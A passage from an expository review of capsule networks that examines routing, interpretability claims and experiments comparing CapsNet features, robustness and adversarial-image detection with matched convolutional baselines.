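If a capsule's length represents the presence of an entity, rotating or shifting the image slightly should change the capsule's direction but not its length. Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested this, and found that capsule lengths before and after the change agreed less as the change got larger. This happened in every layer below the digit capsules and in the primary capsules of the original CapsNet.

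Shifting a digit isn't a fair test of the original CapsNet, because the shift is supposed to activate different capsules. Each primary capsule covers only one patch of the image, and Sabour and colleagues intended an entity's position to be indicated by which capsule is active. This objection doesn't apply to the networks in the main experiment, whose primary capsules each cover the whole image.

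### CapsNet and the wider idea of capsules

In those networks, Mitterreiter and colleagues also used different convolutional layers from the 2017 version, ten routing passes instead of three, and a squashing function that shrinks short vectors less. They needed that function to stack several layers.

The best affNIST network with a single routing layer, the closest in depth to the original CapsNet, had no dead capsules and a routing diversity of 0.31. The best one for CIFAR-10 had a diversity of only 0.06. The original CapsNet has no middle layers, so the results for those layers don't apply to it directly, but they do show that adding layers to its design doesn't produce the deeper tree that would make the routing informative.

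These results also do not rule out every capsule network. A capsule is an idea about how to represent an entity, and CapsNet is one way to build it. Mitterreiter and colleagues point out that nobody has formally defined capsules, which makes it hard even to decide which networks to test. They expect similar problems in the many other designs that use softmax to divide up each lower capsule's output.

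Dividing the shares differently might avoid the dead capsules. In CapsNet, the shares leaving each lower capsule add up to 1, so a higher capsule may receive almost nothing from any lower capsule. In a transformer, the shares arriving at each token add up to 1 instead, so every token receives the same total. Mitterreiter and colleagues give this as the reason attention doesn't have the same gradient problem, although attention isn't meant to build a parse tree.

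### What followed CapsNet

In 2018, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst published a successor that stores an entity's presence separately from its pose and replaces dynamic routing with a statistical clustering procedure. Stacked Capsule Autoencoders (2019) and Flow Capsules (2021) focus on finding better parts for the first layer. Other groups replaced routing with forms of attention.

None of these has brought capsules to the scale of ordinary vision models. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the best capsule network on ImageNet was 60.07 percent accurate, while the best CNNs and transformers of the time exceeded 90 percent. Size is part of the difficulty, since they calculate that the original design would need more than 44 billion weights in its routing layer alone for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

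Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, worked out what the routing procedure is optimizing, which had been unclear since 2017. They prove that every pass raises the quantity

$$\sum_j \big(\lVert s_j\rVert - \arctan \lVert s_j\rVert\big)$$

or leaves it unchanged, and that the routing weights converge. In the example with A and B, this sum is 0.21 in the first pass and 0.35 in the second, and it approaches 0.89 as A's share approaches 1.

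The sum grows faster as a vector gets longer, so concentrating output on a few capsules raises the sum more than spreading the output across many. Repeated passes therefore tend to push the shares toward all or nothing, which is called polarization. In small simulations, Ye and colleagues found that after more than five passes some higher capsules had shrunk to zero while others approached a length of 1.

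Routing weights look more like a parse tree when they polarize, because each part appears to belong to a single whole. But enough routing passes can turn a slight initial preference into a strong connection, so strong connections alone aren't evidence that the network has identified the right parts. The proof shows that the procedure converges, but not that the resulting tree is correct.

In 2021, Hinton himself proposed GLOM, a design without routing, so the network doesn't have to decide which capsule sends its output where. Every location in an image has one vector for each level, such as nose, face and person. Locations that belong to the same face should end up with nearly the same vector at the face level, and the groups of matching vectors form the tree.

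In *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, Modi and Rawat (2026) argue that routing decisions become noisier through successive layers and that the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical. Their proposed network instead computes the vectors for each location directly from the image and the location's coordinates. It represents the relation between a part and its whole as a fixed angle between their vectors, which they call a canonical lock. For example, if a lip's vector is at 30 degrees to the face's vector, that angle should stay the same when both vectors rotate.

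They also object to CapsNet's use of a vector's length to represent whether something is present. A person can see the same shape as a diamond or as a tilted square, and a single length can't express the presence of both.

Modi and Rawat show a face divided into five levels of detail and report small experiments on artificial vectors, in which the vectors for parts settled at right angles to the vector for the whole. They acknowledge that random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, but reply that a network could also learn other arrangements. They leave quantitative results to a later paper, so it is not yet clear whether the hierarchies match the parts a person would identify.

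## An experiment comparing capsule and convolutional features

Capsule networks are said to be easier to interpret than CNNs, but most of the evidence for and against this claim comes from capsule networks alone. In *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020) applied activation maximization to both a capsule network and a CNN. They point out that the black-box label fits all neural networks, including capsule networks, and that the benefit of capsules is hard to judge without comparing their features with those of a CNN.

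They also object to the original demonstration, in which Sabour and colleagues changed one number in a digit capsule and had the reconstruction network redraw the digit. The redrawn digits show how the reconstruction network responds to the change, so they are only indirect evidence about the capsule network. Activation maximization instead produces an input picture for the capsule network without using the reconstruction network.

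### Seven networks and their errors

Punjabi and colleagues copied the 2017 CapsNet and trained six versions of it on MNIST. Routing was either on or off, and the reconstruction loss was absent, weak or strong, with the strong loss weighted 20 times as heavily as the weak one. Without routing, each primary capsule keeps its starting split, sending a tenth of its output to each digit capsule.

The seventh network, the baseline, was a CNN that followed the specification in the 2017 paper. It has three convolutional layers with 256, 256 and 128 channels, two fully connected layers with 328 and 192 units, and a softmax over the ten digits. Sabour and colleagues designed it to do as well as possible on MNIST while using about as much computation as CapsNet. The CNN is much larger, though, with 35.4 million weights and biases compared with 8.2 million in CapsNet, including its reconstruction network.

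The error rates are averages over five training runs:

| Network | Reconstruction loss | Routing | Error rate | Errors in 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | None | – | 0.49% | 49 |
| CapsNet | None | Off | 0.34% | 34 |
| CapsNet | Weak | Off | 0.33% | 33 |
| CapsNet | Strong | Off | 0.33% | 33 |
| CapsNet | None | On | 0.39% | 39 |
| CapsNet | Weak | On | 0.31% | 31 |
| CapsNet | Strong | On | 0.28% | 28 |

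The best CapsNet made 21 fewer errors than the CNN, but the version with neither routing nor reconstruction made 15 fewer. Most of the gain in accuracy must therefore come from something other than routing and reconstruction. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) lists three other special components of CapsNet: the separate grid of weights for each pair of capsules, the squashing function and the margin loss. CapsNet also has larger filters than the CNN, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

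Routing reduced the number of errors only when used with the reconstruction loss. Without that loss, it raised them from 34 to 39. The 2017 paper reports a similar pattern. Increasing the number of routing passes from one, which leaves all the shares equal, to three raised the error rate from 0.34 to 0.35 percent without reconstruction and lowered it from 0.29 to 0.25 percent with it.

These are differences of a few digits, and the baseline's error count also varies on that scale. Sabour and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.39 percent for the same CNN design, or ten fewer errors than in the 2020 experiment. That difference is nearly half the gap between the CNN and the best CapsNet. Punjabi and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are slim, so they turned to other ways of comparing the networks.

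### Images of a 6 and a 1

The experiment used activation maximization with the same two regularizers for every network. The program clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 at each step and applied a 3 by 3 median filter every 100 steps. Using the same regularizers is a strength of the experiment, because different regularizers can make images of one unit look like images of several different units.

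For the digits 6 and 1, the researchers made 100 images each from CapsNet with strong reconstruction, CapsNet without reconstruction, and the CNN. They arranged each set in a grid from highest to lowest activation.

With strong reconstruction, all 100 of CapsNet's images of a 6 showed a loop at the bottom and a tail curving upward. The CNN's images showed vague oblong shapes in the lower half, roughly where the loop of a 6 would be. For the digit 1, the CNN produced mostly vertical lines, while CapsNet's images had more detail and looked more like handwritten digits, though some contained stray marks. Without the reconstruction loss, CapsNet's images of a 6 were so noisy that the shapes were hard to make out.

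Punjabi and colleagues conclude that capsules capture more of what makes up a digit. They think the CNN may recognize a 6 just by detecting an oblong loop near the bottom. They also believe that the capsule for 1 represents more of the ways people write it, such as with a slanted top or a line underneath. Since both networks classify more than 99 percent of digits correctly, the researchers attribute the difference in the images to the capsules' more complex features rather than better classification.

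### The missing CNN

The CapsNet with the clear images differed from the CNN both in having capsules and in having a reconstruction loss. To separate these two effects, the experiment would have needed a fourth set of images:

| | No reconstruction loss | Strong reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | Shapes obscured by noise | Clear 6s |
| CNN | Vague oblong shapes | Not tested |

The comparison between the two CapsNets is sound because they differ only in the reconstruction loss. It shows that capsules alone were not enough to produce clear images. When neither network has the loss, CapsNet has no obvious advantage over the CNN, since the images from both are hard to read.

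The reconstruction loss could plausibly explain the whole difference. The capsule has to record the tail of a 6 as well as the loop so that the reconstruction network can redraw it, even if the loop would be enough to identify the digit. A network without this loss needs to learn only what distinguishes a 6 from the other nine digits. If a CNN also had to redraw its input, its images might show the tail too.

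It is also possible that a reconstruction loss works better with capsules because each digit has its own vector to store details, in which case capsules would be partly responsible for the results. Punjabi and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a comparison with a CNN that has a reconstruction network. They also don't compare images from CapsNets with and without routing, so the images can't show what routing contributes.

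### Probability and capsule length

The two searches may also have had different targets. The loop raised the softmax probability of a digit for the CNN and the length of the digit's capsule for CapsNet.

Suppose the CNN assigns a vague oval a score of 8 for "6" and 0 for every other digit. It assigns a complete 6 a score of 10 for "6", but also scores of 5 for "5" and "0" because of the digit's curves. The probability of "6" is then 99.7 percent for the oval and 98.6 percent for the complete digit. A search for the highest probability would select the oval, although the complete digit has the higher class score.

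A longer capsule for 5 doesn't automatically lower the value for 6, although routing makes the capsules compete to some extent. Punjabi and colleagues also describe a version of the search that aims for a value of 1 for the chosen digit and 0 for the others. Because this version penalizes other long capsules, it would make the two targets more alike, though not identical.

The CNN's images could therefore be vague partly because of the choice of target. Repeating the search with the CNN's class score as the target would be an easy way to check.

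### What clear images leave open

The researchers judged the images by eye, knowing which network and digit each one came from. They did not ask other people to rate the images or to predict either network's response to a new digit. The published images cover only two of the ten digits, although they write that other digits gave similar results.

The CNN must use something besides an oblong loop to tell a 6 from an 8, because an 8 also has a loop in its lower half and the CNN made only 49 errors on the whole test set. The images therefore don't justify concluding that it detects only the loop.

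Similarly, the tails in CapsNet's images don't prove that it needs a tail to recognize a 6, because the tail might lengthen the capsule only slightly. Researchers could test this by erasing the tails from real 6s and measuring how much the capsule shortens and how much the CNN's score falls. If the capsule became much shorter while the CNN's score barely changed, that would be good evidence for the proposed difference.

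The similar error rates of the two networks make it unlikely that the CNN's images are vague because it is a poor classifier, but the reconstruction loss or the choice of target could still be the cause.

### Principal component analysis

To get a numerical measure, Punjabi and colleagues analyzed the capsule vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the direction of length 1 that gives the largest variance:

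$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot v)$$

Here $v$ is a capsule's vector, which differs from image to image, and $w \cdot v$ is its value along the direction $w$. Each component after the first is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all earlier ones, so a capsule with 16 numbers has 16 components.

Suppose a capsule outputs only two numbers, and four images give the vectors (0.3, 0.4), (−0.3, −0.4), (0.08, −0.06) and (−0.08, 0.06). The first principal component is (0.6, 0.8). The four vectors have values of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 along it, with a variance of 0.125. The second is (0.8, −0.6), where the values are 0, 0, 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.005. The first component accounts for 96 percent of the variance, so one number per image would describe this capsule's output almost completely.

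The researchers ran all the test digits through each version of CapsNet and plotted the variance of every component in order, which they call energy compaction. A steep drop means a few directions account for most of the variation. They argue that in a capsule meant to record many properties, the variance should decline more gradually, with the variation spread over many directions.

The decline was most gradual with routing and strong reconstruction, and steepest with neither. A stronger reconstruction loss spread the variation more evenly whether routing was on or off. Routing also helped, but only slightly at every strength of the loss. The researchers conclude that reconstruction may matter more than routing for making capsules work as intended. This is the experiment's best-supported result, because the networks compared differ only in these two settings.

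The plot is weaker evidence about interpretability. Sixteen random numbers would also spread their variance evenly, without containing any information about the image. Rotating all of a capsule's vectors can mix properties such as width and slant, but it would leave the variances of the components unchanged. The plot therefore can't show whether a person could understand the individual numbers.

It also doesn't show an advantage over CNNs. Punjabi and colleagues suggest that a CNN feature may behave more like a vector with its information concentrated in one or two components, but their plot doesn't include a CNN. They could have applied the same analysis to the 192 units in the CNN's last hidden layer.

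### Resizing, shifting and rotating a digit

Another set of experiments tested whether a capsule's vector records how a digit has changed. For changes of size, the procedure was:

1. Take an image of a 7 and make versions that are up to 40 percent larger or smaller.
2. Run them through CapsNet and apply PCA to the resulting capsule vectors.
3. Take the vector for the original 7 and change its value along one component in several steps.
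4. For each changed vector, use activation matching to find an image that produces it.

If the 7 in the resulting images grows steadily as the value along the component changes, that direction in the capsule's vector corresponds to size.

The researchers first tried the component with the largest variance, but the images lost the shape of the original digit. They suspect that this component mainly reflects the capsule's length, which determines the class. When they used the second component instead, the 7 changed size with little distortion. Similar experiments for vertical position and stroke thickness also succeeded.

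Rotation worked poorly. The researchers rotated a digit by up to 45 degrees in each direction to find the components, but in the images produced from the changed vectors, only small parts of a 2 turned. In one direction, the bottom stroke moved while the top stayed nearly still, and in the other, the top moved more easily than the bottom. They suggest that the training data probably included few strongly rotated digits, so training did little to make the network represent large rotations. Training it on rotated digits would test this explanation.

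The successful cases show that a capsule's vector can contain usable information about size, position and thickness. These cases improve on the 2017 demonstration because the pictures don't come from the reconstruction network. But the changes usually involve several of the capsule's numbers at once. Punjabi and colleagues therefore caution that each property may depend on more than one number, contrary to what the 2017 demonstration suggests.

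The evidence is limited because each experiment used one original digit and the researchers chose the component by trial and error. They call the ability to represent such changes a major benefit over CNN features, but they did not run the procedure on the CNN. The activations in a CNN's hidden layers also change when a digit grows, and activation matching can search for images that produce those activations. Without a CNN comparison, the experiments can't show that capsules represent size or thickness better.

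### Related experiments

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of images. *HistoSegCap* (2024), a study of tissue images, suggests this may be because the iterative routing in capsule networks makes most methods for interpreting CNNs hard to apply to them. It also states that no interpretation method designed for capsules exists, although Shahroudnejad and colleagues proposed relevance paths in 2018.

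An earlier experiment did include a CNN when testing how networks represent position. In *On Learning and Learned Data Representation by Capsule Networks*, Lin, Li and Ma (2019) trained a capsule network and a CNN to recognize two overlapping digits. Both networks used the margin loss and had the same number of neurons in corresponding intermediate layers, so the comparison is closer than the one in the 2020 study.

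The researchers then kept one digit fixed and moved the other by up to four pixels in each direction, which gave 81 images. For each image, they recorded the activations in an intermediate layer and used the t-SNE algorithm to place similar lists of activations near each other on a flat map. A network that represented the movement well should produce a map resembling a regular nine-by-nine grid. CapsNet's maps looked smoother and closer to this grid than the CNN's.

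The numerical check contradicts this. Lin and colleagues measured the chamfer distance, which adds up the squared distances from each point on the map to the nearest grid point and from each grid point to the nearest point on the map. A smaller distance means a better match. They write that CapsNet's average distance was more than 1.25 times the CNN's, which would make the CNN's map the better one. They may have accidentally switched the networks' names in that sentence, but until someone resolves the contradiction, the measurement isn't evidence in favor of capsules.

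*No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) provides some support for the finding that routing is not essential. Its capsules had no routing, but in a version with eight numbers per capsule and a reconstruction network, changing one number still visibly changed the redrawn digits. In capsules with 64 or more numbers, changing one had very subtle effects. The objection to the 2017 demonstration applies here too, because the reconstruction network drew the pictures.

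A larger study casts more doubt on the idea that the numbers in a capsule have separate meanings. Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, varied each number over the full range that the trained network used. On MNIST, that range was −0.55 to 0.5, about twice the range in the 2017 demonstration. In some cases, changing one number altered several visible features, which agrees with the caution in the 2020 study.

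They also tested whether the strongest routing connections are enough to explain an answer. They kept the most active convolutional filters and the primary capsules with the strongest connections, set the rest to zero and remeasured accuracy. For CapsNet on MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 95.1 percent when they selected capsules using the connections to all the digits, and to 78.5 percent when they used only the connections to the predicted digit. Some of the discarded filters or capsules must therefore have contributed to the answers. In a network with the routing procedure that Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2018, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, so the result depends on the kind of routing.

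Some researchers still hope that capsules will be easier to interpret. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) notes that saliency maps don't necessarily help people predict how a CNN will respond to new images, and suggests that capsule networks could fill this gap. Neither the 2020 study nor the experiment by Lin and colleagues tested whether people could make such predictions.

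## What a fair comparison between capsules and a CNN requires

The claim that capsule networks are more interpretable than CNNs requires evidence about both kinds of network, but researchers often base it on the design of capsule networks. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025), for example, describes capsule networks as "particularly suitable for tasks requiring interpretability" because they retain the relationships between parts and wholes. A trained CNN might also retain these relationships.

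A picture of what a capsule responds to depends on the network's architecture, but also on the training loss, the training data and the visualization method. If a capsule network produces a clear image of a 6, any of these could be the reason. To credit the capsules, researchers need a baseline network with the same loss, data and visualization method but no capsules.

### A clearer picture from a different loss

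*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) shows how much the loss alone can matter. It compares two single-layer networks, each computing ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. One was trained with cross-entropy and the other with the harmonic loss, which draws the weights for each class toward the center of that class's images. They correctly classified 92.50 and 92.49 percent of the 10,000 test digits, respectively.

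The weights for each class form a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, like Pomerleau's diagrams of ALVINN. With the harmonic loss, these pictures resemble digits, and most weights near the edges are almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy pictures are much harder to read, partly because that loss does not push useless background weights toward zero. If the network with the clear pictures had also contained capsules, someone could easily have attributed the clarity to the capsules.

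### How the choice of baseline reverses a result

In *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu list five differences between CapsNet and an ordinary CNN: separate weights for each pair of capsules, routing, squashing, a margin loss and a reconstruction loss.

They then examined a well-known result from 2017. Sabour and colleagues had trained CapsNet and a CNN on MNIST digits placed at random positions on a larger canvas, stopping CapsNet's training early so that both networks had about the same accuracy on ordinary digits. On affNIST, CapsNet classified 79 percent of the digits correctly and the CNN 66 percent.

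Gu, Tresp and Hu built another CNN with the same two convolutional layers as CapsNet, followed by global average pooling and an output layer. This is closer to the CNNs that researchers normally use for images. They also stopped training it at the same accuracy on ordinary digits, about 99.22 percent.

| Network | Weights and biases | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original CNN baseline | 35.4 million | 66% |
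| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.81% |
| CapsNet without routing, with shared weights | 7.5 million | 93.21% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.11% |

CapsNet is 13 points better than one CNN and 15 points worse than the other, which is the smallest network in the table. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that capsules handle distorted digits better than CNNs.

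(The table gives the original baseline 35.4 million weights, while Sabour and colleagues describe their affNIST baseline as similar in size to CapsNet. This hardly affects the result, because Gu, Tresp and Hu also report 66.08 percent for the larger network.)

The best capsule network in the table differs little from a CNN. Its capsules at different positions share the weights they use to make predictions, whereas each primary capsule in CapsNet has its own. Gu, Tresp and Hu note that without routing, this amounts to a convolution followed by global average pooling, so they attribute the network's high score to the pooling.

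To measure the effect of each component, they changed this network in one respect at a time. These networks trained without early stopping, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on affNIST | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.55% | 1.47 |
| Add dynamic routing | 90.07% | 0.98 |
| Use separate weights for each pair of capsules | 80.49% | 0.34 |
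| Remove squashing | 80.42% | 0.39 |
| Remove the reconstruction loss | 93.49% | 0.46 |
| Replace the margin loss with cross-entropy | 94.67% | 0.43 |

Separate weights lowered accuracy by 13 points, and routing lowered it by more than three. The effects of the two loss functions were smaller than the variation between runs of the unchanged network.

Squashing appears to be very helpful, but partly because the margin loss sets target lengths below 1, which are hard to reach without squashing. Experiments that change one component at a time may therefore overstate a component's contribution, since removing it can also make another component work badly.

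CapsNet also uses larger filters than the original baseline, 9 by 9 instead of 5 by 5. With 5 by 5 filters, CapsNet scored only 70.34 percent on affNIST, which removes about two thirds of its lead. This version was also about one point less accurate than the baseline on ordinary digits, so this comparison isn't perfectly matched either.

A defender of capsules could object that the critics also chose a convenient baseline. The CNN with global average pooling did much worse than CapsNet at recognizing two overlapping digits, because pooling mixes the digits together. Gu, Tresp and Hu then used another CNN, with fully connected layers and large filters, which scored 97.11 percent to CapsNet's 95.18. They acknowledge that no single CNN beat CapsNet on every task. Their results refute the idea that CapsNet can do something a simple CNN can't, but someone who needed one network for all these tasks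 might still reasonably choose CapsNet.

Deeper networks give equally mixed results. *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) compared the capsule network DeepCaps with two CNNs. DeepCaps handled shifted, rotated and resized images better than a CNN of the same depth. Compared with ResNet20, a widely used CNN, it was less accurate on affNIST (87.60 versus 96.39 percent) and on traffic signs, but more accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs (78.66 versus 75.84 percent). Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs. But only the capsule networks had a reconstruction loss, so the comparison can't show that capsules caused the differences. Removing dynamic routing from DeepCaps slightly improved its accuracy on the transformed images in all three datasets.

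These experiments measured accuracy, but a network can be accurate without being interpretable. Gu, Tresp and Hu also examined the meaning of individual numbers in a capsule, which is closer to interpretability.

### What gives single numbers a meaning

The 2017 demonstration that single numbers in a capsule can control properties such as width covered only CapsNet. To find out which components are responsible, Gu, Tresp and Hu compared it with three CNNs, all of which have a layer of 160 units before the output and a reconstruction network:

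- **Plain reconstruction:** the reconstruction network redraws the digit from all 160 activations.
- **Class-conditional reconstruction:** the 160 units form ten groups of 16, one for each digit. The sum of a group is the class score, and the reconstruction network receives only the group of the correct digit, as in CapsNet.
- **Class-conditional reconstruction with squashing:** the network also squashes its vectors, and the length of a group's vector serves as the probability of the digit.

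The researchers changed one activation at a time and looked at the redrawn digits. With plain reconstruction, the digits hardly changed. With class-conditional reconstruction, they changed in ways a person could recognize, and squashing made the changes stronger. The CNNs needed changes of up to 8 in either direction, compared with 0.2 for CapsNet. This is reasonable for activations on a different scale, but it makes the pictures hard to compare by eye.

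They therefore also calculated a compactness score, which is high if only a few numbers respond when a property of the image changes. For rotation, the procedure was:

1. Make several versions of a digit, rotated by different amounts.
2. Run them through the network and record the vector for the correct digit.
3. Calculate how much each number in the vector varies, as a share $p_d$ of the total variance.
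4. Measure how far these shares are from being equal.

For a vector of $D$ numbers, the last step gives

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d \ln (D\,p_d)$$

If a vector has four numbers and all vary equally, the score is 0. If one accounts for 40 percent of the variance and the others for 20 percent each, the score is about 0.05. If only one number varies, the score reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39.

The average scores on MNIST were:

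| Property | CNN, plain | CNN, class-conditional | CNN, class-conditional with squashing | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
| Horizontal position | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
| Vertical position | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Size | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal slant | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical slant | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

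The CNN with both class-conditional reconstruction and squashing scored about 5 to 24 times as high as CapsNet, depending on the property. Both components raised the scores, and routing lowered them. A CNN with these components can therefore do what the 2017 demonstration showed, and do it better on this measure.

It is debatable whether the class-conditional CNN with squashing still counts as a CNN. Gu, Tresp and Hu describe it as equivalent to CapsNet without routing. It groups its units into vectors and uses their lengths as probabilities, which many people would consider the essence of a capsule. If those people are right, the experiment supports capsules and counts only against routing. Without squashing, the class-conditional CNN scored higher than CapsNet for two properties and lower for four, so a more ordinary CNN has no clear advantage.

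All the scores are also very low. A vector of 16 numbers could score 2.77 on a property if only one of its numbers responded to it, but the best result in the table is 0.32. CapsNet scores 0.0026 for size, which means that nearly all the numbers in its vector respond to a similar degree when a digit changes size. Even a high score wouldn't guarantee that a number had a simple meaning, because the same number could respond to both rotation and size.

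### CNNs that redraw their input

The 2020 visual comparison lacked a CNN with a reconstruction loss. Qin, Frosst and colleagues had already built two such networks for a different purpose in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). One reconstructs the image from only the group of units for the predicted class, and the other uses the whole layer. Both have the same number of weights as the CapsNet in the 2019 paper and about the same accuracy, with MNIST error rates of 0.6 or 0.7 percent for all three.

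Qin and colleagues studied adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. If someone alters a 7 so that CapsNet reads it as a 0, the reconstruction network redraws it from the capsule for 0. The redrawn image should look quite different from the altered 7, so a large difference is a warning sign. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of unaltered images would trigger a warning.

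They then designed an attack to evade the warning. It alternates between changing the pixels to produce the wrong label and changing them to bring the image closer to its reconstruction. These are the percentages of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label without triggering the warning:

| Dataset | CapsNet | CNN, class-conditional | CNN, plain reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.7% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
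| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 29.8% | 84.4% | 88.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 79.2% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

CapsNet did best on all three datasets, so a reconstruction loss alone doesn't give a CNN everything that CapsNet has.

The altered images are even more relevant to interpretability. Like activation maximization, this kind of attack follows the gradient to change pixels until the network gives a chosen answer, but it starts from a real image and limits how much each pixel can change. In a random sample of house numbers altered to be classified as 0, many of those made for CapsNet actually looked like a 0. This rarely happened with the CNNs. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on CapsNet succeeded more often when the original and target classes looked alike, which was not true of the CNNs. Qin and colleagues conclude that CapsNet's features are closer to the ones people use.

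This is the best evidence for capsules among the comparisons with a CNN, because all the networks had a reconstruction loss. But it doesn't show which component is responsible, because the class-conditional CNN had neither squashing nor routing. Gu, Tresp and Hu later found that squashing had a large effect on single numbers. Adding squashing to that CNN and repeating the attack would help separate the effects of squashing and routing. The researchers also judged the resemblance themselves, and three of the six had designed CapsNet, so ratings from people who didn't know which network produced each image would be more convincing.

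*Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) adds some support for a different kind of capsule. It compares a new capsule network with a CNN of similar architecture, both trained to classify and redraw images. The researchers transformed the channels of the last layer, for example by rotating them, to see whether the redrawn image changed accordingly. The new network succeeded with almost every transformation except shrinking and had the lowest average error. The original CapsNet seemed to keep redrawing the untransformed image. The new capsules may therefore have an advantage here that CapsNet lacks, although the pictures again come from the reconstruction network.

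### A dataset with known parts

Researchers can't easily check whether a network has found the parts of a handwritten digit, because MNIST has no labels for strokes. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) introduces artificial images whose parts are known exactly, with lines making up characters and characters making up words. Six numbers describe each line: the coordinates of its two ends, its thickness and its brightness.

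This makes it possible to divide the task into finding the parts in an image and working out the whole from them. CapsNet could fail at either step.

Levi and van der Wilk first trained CapsNet and a CNN to classify single characters, using between 100 and 60,000 training images. With few images, the CNN was significantly more accurate. They then trained another CNN to find the lines in each image and gave its internal activations, instead of the image, to new copies of both classifiers. Both now learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well.

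CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding the parts. Once it had information about them, it combined them no better than the CNN did, even though routing is meant to help with that task.

A SetTransformer, which applies attention to an unordered list, did better still, classifying characters from a list of their lines with the fewest examples. The comparison with CapsNet isn't quite fair, because the SetTransformer received the exact lines while CapsNet received another network's imperfect estimate of them. In a separate task, the SetTransformer had to assign each line to its character in images with up to three characters. With two or more layers, it had less than a tenth of the error of any other network tested, but CapsNet wasn't tested on this task.

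The study repeated every experiment with five random seeds, which makes an accidental result less likely. However, its CNN is not a matched baseline for CapsNet. The CNN has several modern features, including global average pooling and an extra input that gives the position of each pixel, while CapsNet came from a public implementation with default settings. The advantage with few images could be due to any of these differences. The experiments measure how well the networks perform but don't test whether a particular capsule represents a particular line. The dataset would allow that test, for example by checking whether a capsule's vector predicts the position of a line's ends.

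Claims that capsules beat CNNs have continued despite such results. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data*, from April 2026, cites six studies from 2018 to 2021 as confirmation that capsule networks classify images better than baseline CNNs. The studies cover subjects such as brain tumors, lung cancer and traffic signs. "Baseline" can mean a different CNN in each study, so these six results don't establish a general advantage.

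In the paper, a plain capsule network was more accurate than a simple CNN on CIFAR-10 (89.4 against 88.2 percent) but less accurate on MNIST (96.6 against 98.8 percent). Its MNIST error rate of 3.4 percent is about ten times the 0.35 percent that Sabour and colleagues reported for CapsNet with three routing passes and no reconstruction. The two capsule networks have almost the same design, so differences in training can affect accuracy more than the choice between a capsule network and a CNN.

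### Controls for a visual comparison

A fair comparison of feature visualizations would need at least these controls:

| Control | How to apply it | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Stop training both networks at the same test accuracy | The better classifier produces clearer pictures |
| Parameters | Use about the same number of weights and the same filter sizes | A larger network or larger filters capture more detail |
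| Reconstruction loss | Use it in both networks or neither, with the same strength and the same class-conditional input | Having to redraw the image produces the detail |
| Visualization target | Maximize comparable quantities, and repeat with an alternative | One target favors complete digits and the other doesn't |
| Regularizer | Use the same settings for both, and repeat over a range of settings | The chosen settings happen to suit one network |
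| Random seeds | Train several copies of each network and start the search from several images | One training run or starting image was unusual |
| Untrained network | Make pictures from both architectures before training | The architecture or regularizer creates the shapes without any learning |

Random seeds matter especially when differences are small. In the 2017 paper, adding routing without reconstruction raised CapsNet's error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. The standard deviation over three runs was more than 0.03 percentage points for both versions, so this difference is too small to show that routing had an effect.

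An untrained network is an easy control to add. Its capsule for 6 has no connection yet with the digit 6, so if its pictures already contained smooth, curved strokes, similar strokes in the trained network's pictures would not be evidence of what the capsule had learned. The test that exposed the weakness of guided backpropagation used the same kind of control.

Some controls conflict. Two networks with the same number of weights may need different amounts of computation, and training them to the same accuracy may mean stopping one of them early. Researchers can run the comparison under each control in turn. If the capsule network has the clearer pictures every time, the choice of control can't explain the result.

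### Objections to requiring a baseline

Researchers can test some claims about capsules without a CNN, such as whether one number in a capsule follows a digit's slant or whether a parse tree forms. These tests show whether the capsule network is interpretable in that respect, regardless of how a CNN would have done. A CNN baseline is necessary only for claims that the capsule network is *more* interpretable than a CNN, or that its capsules make it interpretable.

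Choosing what to compare a capsule with is harder, because a digit capsule outputs 16 numbers and an ordinary class unit outputs one. Gu, Tresp and Hu solved this by dividing a CNN's last hidden layer into groups of 16. However, the more a CNN resembles a capsule network, the less a comparison reveals about capsules as a whole, although it can still isolate the effect of a component that differs, such as routing. To compare complete designs, researchers could instead ask people to predict each network's answers to new images, which does not require matching internal parts.

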